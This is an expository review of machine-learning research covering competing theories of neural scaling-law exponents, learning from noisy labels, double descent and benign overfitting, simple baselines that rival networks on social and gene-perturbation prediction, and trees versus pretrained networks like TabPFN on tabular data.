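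These are good tests because the researchers didn't adjust the prediction to fit the learning curves. But even with the largest datasets, only a few tens of tokens of context (a few sentences) were useful. On WikiText, links between tokens fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the researchers used only shorter distances. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of more than 100,000. These experiments don't show whether the same exponent holds at that scale.

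### Power laws without power laws in the data

Michaud and colleagues trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data, as do Cagnetta and colleagues. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data do not. They trained transformers on random walks, which are like the journeys of a traveller who leaves each town by a random road. There are about 8,000 towns, joined by about 53,000 roads placed at random, and the transformers have to predict the next town. The data contain no power law, because all the towns are about equally popular and the link between the traveller's present and later positions fades exponentially.

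The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about 0.75 for data. The power law fitted the results with an average squared error about 24 times smaller than an exponential curve's.

A learner that simply counted how often each town follows each other town would also show a power law in its loss. The errors in its estimated probabilities shrink as 1/√D, and the reducible loss depends on the squares of those errors, so the reducible loss shrinks as 1/D. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for either theory unless the theory also predicts the exponent.

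The researchers also trained models on web text and on simplified versions of it. In the simplest version, each token depended only on the one before it. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 across all the versions, although the exponent for model size changed steadily. Looking further back than the previous token doesn't help a model predict the simplest text, so the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues cannot explain why more data still helps there. The frequency account might explain it, because some pairs of words are still much more common than others.

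A power law can also come from the training process. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a network must cross barriers to acquire new abilities. If the barrier heights follow an exponential distribution, the times taken to cross them follow a power law.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that the main exponents are the same for all current language models. Their formula for the loss is

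L = c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/l + L₀

Here t is the amount of training (the sum of the step sizes), m is the width of the network, l is its number of layers, and L₀ is the irreducible error. The data and the network's design change the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃, but not the exponents.

They attribute the exponent of 1/3 to softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. When the right token is nearly certain, the model must keep increasing its score to bring its probability closer to 1, but the gradient shrinks as the probability grows, so each further improvement takes longer. In ordinary pretraining every step uses new text, so loss also falls roughly as D^(−1/3), where D is the amount of text, and halving the reducible loss takes about eight times as much text.

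When Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Chinchilla data exponent is also close to 1/3, at 0.28 in the original analysis and 0.37 in the corrected one. But many theories could produce values near 1/3, and the evidence from the Pythia models is less conclusive for the width and depth terms. Liu and Gore present the proposal as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

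The random walks do not contradict it, because the mechanism requires one outcome to be nearly certain, and each town has about 13 equally likely successors. The exponent of 0.5 for web text is harder to reconcile with a universal exponent of 1/3.

Even a fixed exponent may not permanently limit how quickly loss falls with more data. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*, prove that a small weighted selection of examples can in principle replace a very large dataset with almost no effect on training. Loss would then fall faster than the usual power law as the selection grows. The gain could be large, since with an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

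In practice, making the selection requires having the large dataset first. The size of the selection also grows as (log D)^m, where m is now the number of dimensions of each example. For a trillion examples with only ten dimensions, this is more than a trillion, ignoring constants. The proof therefore shows that a better scaling law is possible, but doesn't yet provide a way to train language models on less text.

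### What would decide between the theories

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of theory. Ten times as much text removes 28% of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.141, 54% if it is 1/3 and 68% if it is 0.5.

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by training the same network on texts with different values of g and b. The exponent should change with the text according to Cagnetta and colleagues, whereas Liu and Gore expect only the coefficients to change. The measured exponents for TinyStories and WikiText differ, and both are far below 1/3, which favours Cagnetta and colleagues at that scale. Liu and Gore reply that the two theories may describe different stages of training. Early on, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, the statistics of the text may determine the exponent. Later, when the predictions are sharper, the exponent may approach 1/3. Experiments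 with much more text could show whether both exponents rise towards 1/3 or remain different.

Both sides would also have to treat the irreducible error the same way. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving it out of a fit can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues measured exponents from the total loss, while Liu and Gore estimated the irreducible part and subtracted it. This difference may explain some of the gap between their exponents.

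A further test would vary the amount of unique text and the number of training steps separately. In the accounts based on rare cases, skills or context, new text helps because it contains information the old text lacked. Liu and Gore argue instead that, once a dataset is large and varied enough, further gains may come from more training steps, possibly on the same text. When Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, too many passes over the same text made the loss rise. That dataset may have been too small for Liu and Gore's claim to apply, but Liu and Gore don't specify how large a dataset has to be.

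## What does noise do to large networks, and when do simple models match them?

Most theories of why more data helps assume the training labels are correct, but large datasets usually contain many wrong ones because nobody can check millions of examples by hand. A network can still learn from such data if the errors are random, because they average out.

Suppose someone replaces 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with random ones. A random label is right one time in ten, so the right label appears on 20% + 8% = 28% of the examples, and each wrong label on 8%. In general, with K classes and a share r of random labels, the right label has a frequency of 1 − r + r/K and each wrong label r/K. The difference is 1 − r, so the right label remains the most common unless every label is random.

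The average loss is lowest when a network's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. After training on many such pictures of cats, the network should give "cat" a probability of 28% and every other class 8%. Its first guess is then right, although its confidence is far too low.

Averaging out label noise only works with enough similar examples. Among 100 similar pictures of cats, about 28 have the right label, give or take 4 or 5, and about 8 have any particular wrong one, give or take 3. But if a rare subgroup has only one picture, there is nothing to average, and its label has a 72% chance of being wrong.

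### How much random noise a network can take

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how much label noise deep networks can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures, added many randomly labelled ones for each, and tested the trained networks on correct labels.

| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Frequency of the right label | Frequency of each wrong label | Test accuracy |
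|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5 | 16.8% | 0.1% | 70% (best five guesses) |

Larger networks coped better. On MNIST with 100 random labels per correct one, a network without hidden layers scored only about 40%.

The errors cancel during training. With α random labels for each correct one and m classes, the average loss on a picture is

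[1/(1+α)]·(−ln p_right) + [α/(1+α)]·(1/m)·Σₖ(−ln pₖ)

The first term pulls the network towards the right answer. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, so it lowers the network's confidence without favouring any wrong class. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a small network directly on this average loss, its accuracy did not fall as α rose. In ordinary training, the random labels in each small sample only approximately cancel out, so larger samples gave better results.

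Noise raises the amount of data needed. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when α was 10 and about 10,000 when α was 50. A rough calculation predicts a similar increase. With n correct labels, the right answer leads each wrong one by n on average, while chance variation in the counts grows as √(n(1+α)). To keep the lead large relative to this variation, n must grow in proportion to 1 + α, which is 4.6 times larger when α is 50 than when it is 10.

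In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, with unlimited data, suitable networks reach the best possible accuracy under this kind of noise as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K for K classes, or 90% for ten classes.

### Errors that do not cancel

Suppose the people labelling photographs mistake 60% of the huskies in snow for wolves. Training on more photographs then makes the network more certain of the wrong answer, because "wolf" is the most common label for such pictures.

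Rolnick and colleagues examined a mild form of this problem on MNIST by adding 20 noisy labels per correct one and making some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. But the noise in their experiments depended only on the class, not on the picture. The right label can be the most common one for huskies overall but not for huskies in snow, so these results don't show that networks can handle the mistakes people actually make.

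Filtering the data is therefore still worthwhile. Whisper's developers, for example, removed machine-made transcripts from their loosely labelled audio. Transcription software often repeats its mistakes, so adding more of its transcripts would not have cancelled them out.

Filtering also reduces the data and computation needed when the errors are random. In the MNIST experiment, lowering the number of random labels per correct label from 50 to 10 cut the training set needed for 90% accuracy from about 510,000 examples to about 22,000. Rolnick and colleagues found that correct labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones. However, a filter may also remove rare but correctly labelled examples.

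### Networks that can fit random labels

The averaging argument assumes that a network gives similar answers to similar pictures, but a large network can also memorise a separate answer for each one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. The networks fitted the new labels almost perfectly, even though those labels had no relation to the pictures.

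| Network | Weights | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on real labels | The same with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 76.1% | 81.2% |
| Three hidden layers, no convolution | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 50.5% | 50.4% |

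After training on random labels, every network scored about 10% on the test pictures, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

This was a puzzle because a standard explanation of why learners work on new data is that they cannot fit just anything. One measure of this is Rademacher complexity, the average success of a family of functions H at matching random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1:

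R = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

If R is small, low training error implies low test error. R is close to its maximum of 1 for networks that can fit any labels, so the theory doesn't guarantee that they will have low test error. Yet the same networks, trained the same way on real labels, did well on test data.

Regularisation could not explain the results either. The last column of the table shows results with weight decay and, for the convolutional networks, random cropping of the pictures. This helped, but Inception did well without it. The choice of network mattered far more. All four networks fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy ranged from 50% to 89%. Many different functions fit the same training data, and test accuracy depends on which one training finds.

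*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that older theory already explains why large networks can fit noise and still generalize. A model that is able to represent complicated solutions can still do well on new data if it prefers simple ones. The paper's example is a polynomial of order 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but it produces a straight line when the data lie on one.

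A bound that he cites makes this precise. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

P(h) is the weight given to the function h before seeing the data. If simpler functions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69 times the size in bits of a compressed file describing the trained network, plus a small correction.

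With 50,000 training pictures and δ = 0.05, if a network that fits the real labels could be compressed to 1,000 bytes, its test error would be at most 24 percentage points above its training error. If the same network instead memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes, it would have to contain at least 166,000 bits of information, and the bound would exceed 100%, which guarantees nothing.

The bound applies after training, so it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds compressible solutions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the problem as open to philosophical dispute, because the learner succeeds even though its family of functions isn't simple. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks first trained on random labels sometimes learned a later task better, but specialisation in the later layers could also make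 them worse at it.

Wilson also reproduced the CIFAR-10 results with a Gaussian process, a kind of kernel method, which fitted noisy labels perfectly and still did reasonably well on new pictures. The ability to fit noise and still succeed is therefore not a reason to expect deep networks to beat kernel methods. Learned features remain a better explanation, and Wilson counts them among the ways deep networks are distinctive.

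### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error first falls and then rises as a model grows. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found that it can then fall again. They trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. Test error peaked near the size at which a network could just fit its training labels, then fell as the networks grew larger.

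Curve fitting shows why. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through ten given points, and if the points are noisy, it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand coefficients, infinitely many polynomials pass through the same points, and a method that keeps the coefficients small can produce a much smoother curve.

Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which its average training error is close to zero. Test error should peak when the training set is about that size. Training longer raises the effective complexity, so test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single run.

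More data can make a model worse near the peak, because a larger training set moves the peak to larger models. Some transformers that translated German into English had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 examples than on 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) finds the same effect in linear models.

The peak appears only when the model is near the size at which it can just fit the training data and training continues until it does. Label noise makes the peak much higher, though Nakkiran and colleagues saw one on CIFAR-100 without added noise. Stopping training early usually removes it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers. The scaling laws for those models therefore provide little evidence about what happens when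 a developer trains on a small, noisy dataset for many epochs.

### When overfitting is harmless

Double descent shows that larger models can recover from the peak in test error, but memorising noise may still make them less accurate. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to their test error as the amount of noisy training data grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible, catastrophic if the method ends up no better than guessing, and tempered if the error settles in between.

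A method that copies the label of the most similar training example shows tempered overfitting. When there are ten classes and 80% of the labels are random, it is right only 28% of the time, however many examples it has. A vote among the 100 most similar examples would nearly always give the right answer, provided that their true class is the same as the new example's.

For linear regression, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when overfitting is benign. They studied the solution that fits every training example exactly with the smallest possible weights. Let λᵢ be the variance of the inputs along their i-th most variable direction. If the first k directions are the important ones, the error due to noise is roughly proportional to

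σ²·(k/n + n/R), where R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of examples, and the sums run over the remaining, less variable directions. R is roughly the number of those directions that matter, and it equals their total number if they all vary equally.

For example, with 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the factor in brackets is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so memorising the noise adds very little error. The fitted weights spread the noise over 100,000 tiny adjustments, which mostly cancel on a new input. With only 2,000 weak directions, the factor would be about 0.5. Benign overfitting therefore requires far more weak directions than examples. The total variance of the weak directions must also be small compared with the number of examples, or the method will distort the real pattern.

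Image networks usually don't meet these conditions, because the number of pixels per image stays fixed as the dataset grows. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from vehicles after randomly changing some training labels. When the network fitted every label, more noise raised the test error, and extra data did not remove the increase. Networks that stopped training early behaved benignly. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves for simple networks that overfitting gradually becomes benign as the input dimension grows.

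A large network can recover the right answer from very noisy labels, most reliably when something stops it from memorising each label. Early stopping does this, as does a dataset too large for the network to fit.

### Outcomes that the inputs barely determine

Averaging can overcome wrong training labels, but not irreducible error. For example, two children with identical records may later do very differently at school.

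*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well six outcomes at age 15 could be predicted from earlier data. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. They covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected through interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine.

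Contestants saw these outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept back the rest, and used part of it for the final scoring. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions. The organisers scored them with

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true outcome, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. Always predicting the average gives a score of 0, and perfect predictions give 1.

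The best R² scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if you predicted the average for everyone. For an R² of 0.05, it is about 2.5% smaller.

The organisers compared these results with a linear or logistic regression that used four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best submissions, many of which used complex machine learning, were only somewhat better than this regression, and many others were worse.

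The teams also made very similar errors. Even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the actual outcomes. The size of the error depended strongly on which family was being predicted and only weakly on the method. The hardest cases were often unusual, such as a child with very high or very low grades.

This is good evidence that a cleverer method would not have helped much with these data, but weaker evidence that the outcomes are unpredictable. Contestants had about 2,100 families with known outcomes and six times as many variables, so the data may have contained a useful pattern that was too hard to find. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. Salganik and colleagues limit their conclusion to these outcomes, variables and families.

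### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

A similar comparison in cell biology included foundation models. In a perturbation experiment, researchers turn one or two genes in a cell up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many pairs of genes to test them all, so several groups pretrained networks on data from millions of single cells, hoping to predict the results of new experiments.

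*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, Nature Methods, 2025) compared five such foundation models and two other deep networks with very simple rules. One test used data from experiments that activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of those genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half.

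The simplest useful rule adds up the separate effects of genes A and B:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y_A and y_B are the activity levels measured after changing only gene A and only gene B, respectively, and y₀ is the level in untreated cells. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet all seven networks had substantially larger errors.

The rule works because the effects are close to additive. Of 124,000 measurements (1,000 genes for each of 124 pairs), only 5,035, about 4%, differed detectably from the sum. No network was better at finding these exceptions than a rule that predicts no change, although they are where a flexible model should be most useful.

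In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of changing single genes that were absent from the training experiments. No network consistently beat either a linear model or the average over all the training experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to be fair. They asked the networks' developers to check their code, and when one group's correction made its model worse, they reported the original results. But they limited further training to three days, mostly kept the default settings, and used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

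Pretraining did help when it used data from perturbation experiments. A linear model that learned its description of each perturbation from experiments on a different cell line consistently beat everything else. Pretraining on general collections of cells added little, which suggests that these collections contained too little information about what happens when a gene changes, even though they covered millions of cells.

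### Replies and later results

Other groups found similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, a Pfizer study, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report that a simple baseline beat the leading deep networks. In *Systema*, a comparison on ten datasets, predicting average effects did about as well as three established networks. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) lists several more benchmarks in which single-cell foundation models did not reliably beat simple methods.

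The main reply is that average error can be a misleading measure of success. Predicting the average gives a fairly small error for most experiments, but it gives the same answer for every gene, so it can't help a biologist choose which gene to target. A network can have a larger average error and still be more informative. For instance, a network that predicts every change in the right direction but at twice its true size has exactly the same error as one that predicts no change.

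*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that, on artificial data, a foundation model captured the main direction of the response, with a correlation of 0.70, and its predictions nearly always identified the right perturbation. Yet its error over all genes was larger than the error from predicting the average.

In *STRAND* (2026), a newer network beat a linear model on a measure of whether predictions distinguish between perturbations. The network scored between 7.11 and 7.23, while the linear model scored 5.0, the chance level, in every cell line. The network's developers ran this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* mentions several other benchmarks in which foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

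The networks don't always do better under a different measure, however. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test in which two of the networks from the Nature Methods study did little better than chance at identifying which gene had caused an observed change in an unfamiliar cell line. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), all the models reproduced a cell's overall activity after a perturbation, but their predictions of the change itself correlated only modestly with the truth. Most of a cell's activity stays the same, so the overall profile is much easier to predict than the change.

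As of 2026, simple models remain hard to beat on average error, but some networks seem better at distinguishing between perturbations. Which result matters more depends on how the biologist will use the prediction.

### Why a simple model can tie with a network

A simple model can match a large network because the best achievable accuracy is low, because there are too few independent examples, or because the task is close to additive. The appropriate response depends on the cause.

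A large irreducible error lowers the best possible score and shrinks the differences between methods. Suppose the inputs determine 20% of the variation in an outcome, and a regression captures nine-tenths of that predictable part. It scores an R² of 0.18 against 0.20 for a perfect model, a difference that could easily go undetected in a small test. If the inputs determined all of the variation, the scores would be 0.90 and 1.00. Raising the 0.20 limit takes better inputs rather than a larger network. Differences between methods may also be small on noisy financial series.

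When there are too few independent examples, a better prediction is possible, but the network does not have enough data to learn it. Even a large dataset can contain few independent examples. The experiments on pairs of genes measured 19,264 genes but gave the networks only 162 different perturbations to learn from. The remedy is more examples or pretraining on closely related data, such as the perturbation data from another cell line that helped the linear model.

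When the task is close to additive, the simple model may be very accurate. A network could learn the same sum, but it needs data to learn what the simple model assumes. Additivity can also depend on the experiment. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) also finds that the additive rule is competitive for pairs of genes, but warns that it may fail where genes interact strongly or their effects depend on cell type.

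All three can occur together in clinical risk prediction. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of 10,000 patients will have a stroke within a year, and has 500 measurements of each. That makes five million numbers, but if 1% of the patients have a stroke, there are only 100 strokes to learn from. Whether a patient has a stroke also depends on events after the measurements. And if age, blood pressure and smoking each add a roughly fixed amount to the risk on the scale that logistic regression uses, there is little else for a network to learn.

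The hospital can test which reason matters most. It can train both models on a quarter, a half and all of the records. If the network's error is still falling quickly as it reaches the full set, more patients would probably help it. If both models' errors have leveled off, the hospital can add a new kind of input, such as brain scans, and see whether the error drops. If it does, the old inputs were limiting accuracy. The comparison may also change, because a network, unlike a regression, can learn features from a scan. To check for additivity, the hospital can add products of the measurements to the regression, such as age times blood pressure. If there are enough strokes to estimate these terms and they don't improve predictions for new patients, the relationship is probably close to additive, at least for the pairs it tried.

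## Do large networks now beat decision trees on tabular data?

A hospital's patient records form a table, with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. Bank loan records and shop sales records have the same form. For decades, most people who made predictions from tables used decision trees, usually gradient-boosted ones, and they continued to after neural networks became the standard method for images and text.

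Tables lack the regularities that networks exploit in other data. Every pixel in a photograph measures brightness, and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. A table of patients may have columns for age in years, postcode and dose in milligrams, and the order of the columns means nothing. Values are often skewed. Most hospital bills, for example, are small, but a few are enormous, and one enormous bill can swamp the other inputs in a network's weighted sums. A tree only tests whether a bill is above a threshold such as 10,000, so bills of 20,000 and 20 million give the same result. Many columns, such as the patient's file number, are useless for prediction.

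Tables also have little in common that a network could learn by pretraining. An edge looks much the same in photographs of cats and cars, so what a network learns from one helps with the other. But the number 3 may mean three children in one table and stage 3 cancer in another.

### Why trees won in 2022

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared three tree methods with four networks on 45 datasets. They capped the training sets at 10,000 rows in their main tests and tried about 400 settings of each method on each dataset. The trees trained faster and were more accurate however many settings the researchers tried. The accuracy gap was wider when some columns held categories, such as occupation, but most of it remained when every column was numerical.

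To find out why, the researchers altered the tables and watched which methods suffered. In one experiment they smoothed the training answers, replacing each with a weighted average over similar rows:

ỹ(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K shrinks as the rows x and xᵢ become less alike. Even light smoothing made the trees much less accurate but barely affected the networks. Apparently the networks had never learned the irregular detail that smoothing removes. For example, the number of orders at a shop may jump at the price where delivery becomes free. A tree can represent that jump with one test on price, while a network tends to learn a gradual slope.

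Useless columns hurt the simpler networks more than the trees. Gradient-boosted trees lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted the less important half of the columns. Deleting less important columns helped the simpler networks catch up, and adding columns of random numbers left them further behind.

The researchers traced this weakness to rotation, which replaces the columns with mixtures of them. With two columns a and b, a rotation might give

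u = 0.8a + 0.6b and v = −0.6a + 0.8b

The rotation loses no information, since a = 0.8u − 0.6v. But if a is age, a tree that could test whether age is above 65 in one step now needs a long series of tests on u and v. A simple network begins by forming weighted sums of all its inputs, so it learns equally well from either version. This insensitivity to rotation is built into the network's design, whereas an image network learns insensitivity to lighting from labels. When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated every table at random, the order reversed and the networks beat the trees.

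In a real table, each original column usually means something on its own, so indifference to rotation is a handicap. The network has to learn which directions matter before it can ignore the rest. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Networks can beat kernel methods because they learn the relevant directions, but trees split on the original columns, which are already a good guess at those directions.

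The study included only tables with at least 3,000 rows, which excluded most of the small tables where pretrained networks later did best.

### How TabPFN learns from artificial tables

TabPFN, a family of networks from the company Prior Labs, gets around the lack of shared structure by learning a general procedure for making predictions from a table. It learns this from tables that a computer program has invented. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the program makes one:

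1. It picks the number of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random diagram of causes, in which arrows connect variables without ever forming a loop.
3. For each row, it gives random values to the variables that have no causes. It then follows the arrows and computes every other variable from its causes, using randomly chosen formulas and some random noise.
4. It selects one variable as the answer and others as the columns.

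An invented table might have a column a, a column b equal to a² plus noise, and an answer that is "yes" whenever b exceeds a third column. The columns have no names and don't represent anything real.

During pretraining, the network receives the answers for some rows of such a table and must predict the answers for the others. Let D be the rows with answers, x a further row and y its answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss of the network's predictions q(y | x, D), averaged over all the invented tables. The lowest possible average belongs to the Bayesian prediction:

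p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here φ is one recipe for generating a table, consisting of a diagram and its formulas. The equation averages the predictions of all recipes, weighting each by how well it explains the rows in D. Computing this average directly is infeasible, but a network can learn to approximate it. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the first TabPFN in these terms and reports that it was pretrained on millions of synthetic tables.

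To use the model on a real table, you give it all the training rows with their answers, together with the new rows. It predicts the new answers in a single pass, without changing any weights. TabPFN-3 first processes the table column by column, so that it can take account of how the values in a column are distributed. It then condenses each row into a single vector. Finally, attention lets the training rows exchange information and lets each new row draw on them. If the answers are classes, the output is a weighted vote of the training rows:

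p = Σ αₙyₙ, with αₙ = softmaxₙ(q·kₙ / √d)

The vector q comes from the new row, kₙ comes from training row n, and yₙ has a 1 for that training row's class and 0 for every other class. This resembles a kernel method, except that the similarity between two rows depends on the rest of the table and on what the network learned in pretraining. By default, the model averages eight such predictions, each from a differently arranged and rescaled copy of the table.

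| Version | Most training rows | Most columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1 million | 200 (2,000 with 100,000 rows) | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1 million | 6,000 | 220 million |

These limits come from the developer, and other sources sometimes give lower ones. For example, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives a limit of 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5.

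TabPFN therefore depends on a very large artificial dataset. Version 3 trained only on synthetic tables, which totaled more than 8 trillion tokens. The network is fairly small, and even version 3.5 has fewer parameters than the larger vision transformer of 2020.

Developers add human knowledge through the program that generates the tables, much as Brooks argued about training data in general. For example, TabPFN-2.5 did badly on rapidly oscillating patterns, so its developers improved how the program generates them. They also added tables with spatial structure, because real tables often contain longitudes and latitudes. A rival model, Mitra, also trains on tables generated by tree ensembles, which should help it learn the abrupt boundaries that trees fit easily.

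The latest version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), addresses two of the old weaknesses. The network now receives each value's rank within its column. Replacing every income with its logarithm doesn't change the ranks, so skew matters much less, as it does for a tree. The network also receives sines and cosines of each value at several frequencies, which help it distinguish values that are close together.

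### What the benchmarks found before TabPFN-3

In 2025, *TabArena* tested 16 methods on 51 datasets that its curators picked by hand from 1,053. They accepted 12 of the 47 datasets they counted in the 2022 benchmark. For most methods, they tried the default configuration and 200 random ones.

CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first when each method used its single best setting. When the researchers instead combined several tuned versions of each method, the top three were TabM, a network; LightGBM, which uses boosted trees; and RealMLP, another network. They also found that choosing settings on a single validation set favours methods that already combine many models, as boosting does. The 2022 study used a single validation set, which may explain part of the trees' earlier lead.

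TabPFN v2 could handle only the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, and it won by a large margin on these. But a mixture of all the methods beat every individual one, so the researchers called the contest between trees and networks a "false dichotomy".

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to collecting data in *OmniTabBench*. They downloaded 8,558 datasets from public collections and used a language model and fixed rules to reduce them to 3,030. Of these, 1,815 were small enough for TabPFN v2. The table shows how often each family came first on those 1,815 datasets, and the average properties of the datasets where it did.

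| | Trees | Ordinary networks | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of datasets won | 31.6% | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| Rows | 6,144 | 8,260 | 2,773 |
| Share of columns holding categories | 44% | 57% | 37% |
| Skewness of the columns | 0.796 | 0.645 | 0.625 |

Ordinary networks did best on tables with more rows and more categories, trees on tables with skewed columns, and TabPFN on tables with few rows. The skewness of a column x with mean μ and standard deviation σ is the absolute value of the average of ((x − μ)/σ)³, which is zero for a symmetrical column. These differences are larger than chance would explain, except that networks and TabPFN hardly differ on skewness. They are averages over hundreds of tables, so they are only a rough guide to any particular one.

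The near-tie is less informative than the number of datasets suggests. Jiang and colleagues left every method on standard settings, and each boosted-tree program built only 100 trees. They also clipped most numerical columns at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which removed detail that a tree could have used. For example, the richest 5% of customers in a table would all appear to have the same income. Nobody checked most of these datasets by hand, whereas TabArena's curators rejected 95% of the datasets they inspected, often as duplicates or unrealistic tasks.

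The scoring also favoured families with more members, because Jiang and colleagues took the best test score in each family for each dataset. They ran three tree programs and at least three ordinary networks but only one TabPFN. If there were three models in each of the larger families and all seven models were equally good, TabPFN would get about 14% of the wins by chance. It won 34.5% and had the best average rank, so it did considerably better than the three-way tie suggests.

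### Does TabPFN-3 win on a million rows?

Prior Labs claims that TabPFN-3, which appeared in May 2026, beats gradient-boosted trees on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns, even when the trees are tuned for eight hours. The main evidence comes from the company's own collection of 13 datasets with at least 100,000 training rows, only four of which reach a million. TabPFN-3 also had the best average rank on 14 large datasets from the public TALENT benchmark.

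The TabArena leaderboard supports the more general claim that pretrained networks now lead. In the copy in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the top four single models, including TabPFN-3, are all pretrained. Prior Labs reports that by September 2026, every entry in the top ten was either a pretrained network or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first of 89. Its strongest version beat RealMLP, the best method without pretraining, in 96% of comparisons, though a win rate doesn't show how large the wins were. TabArena's tables have at most 100,000 training rows, so it cannot test the claim about a million rows.

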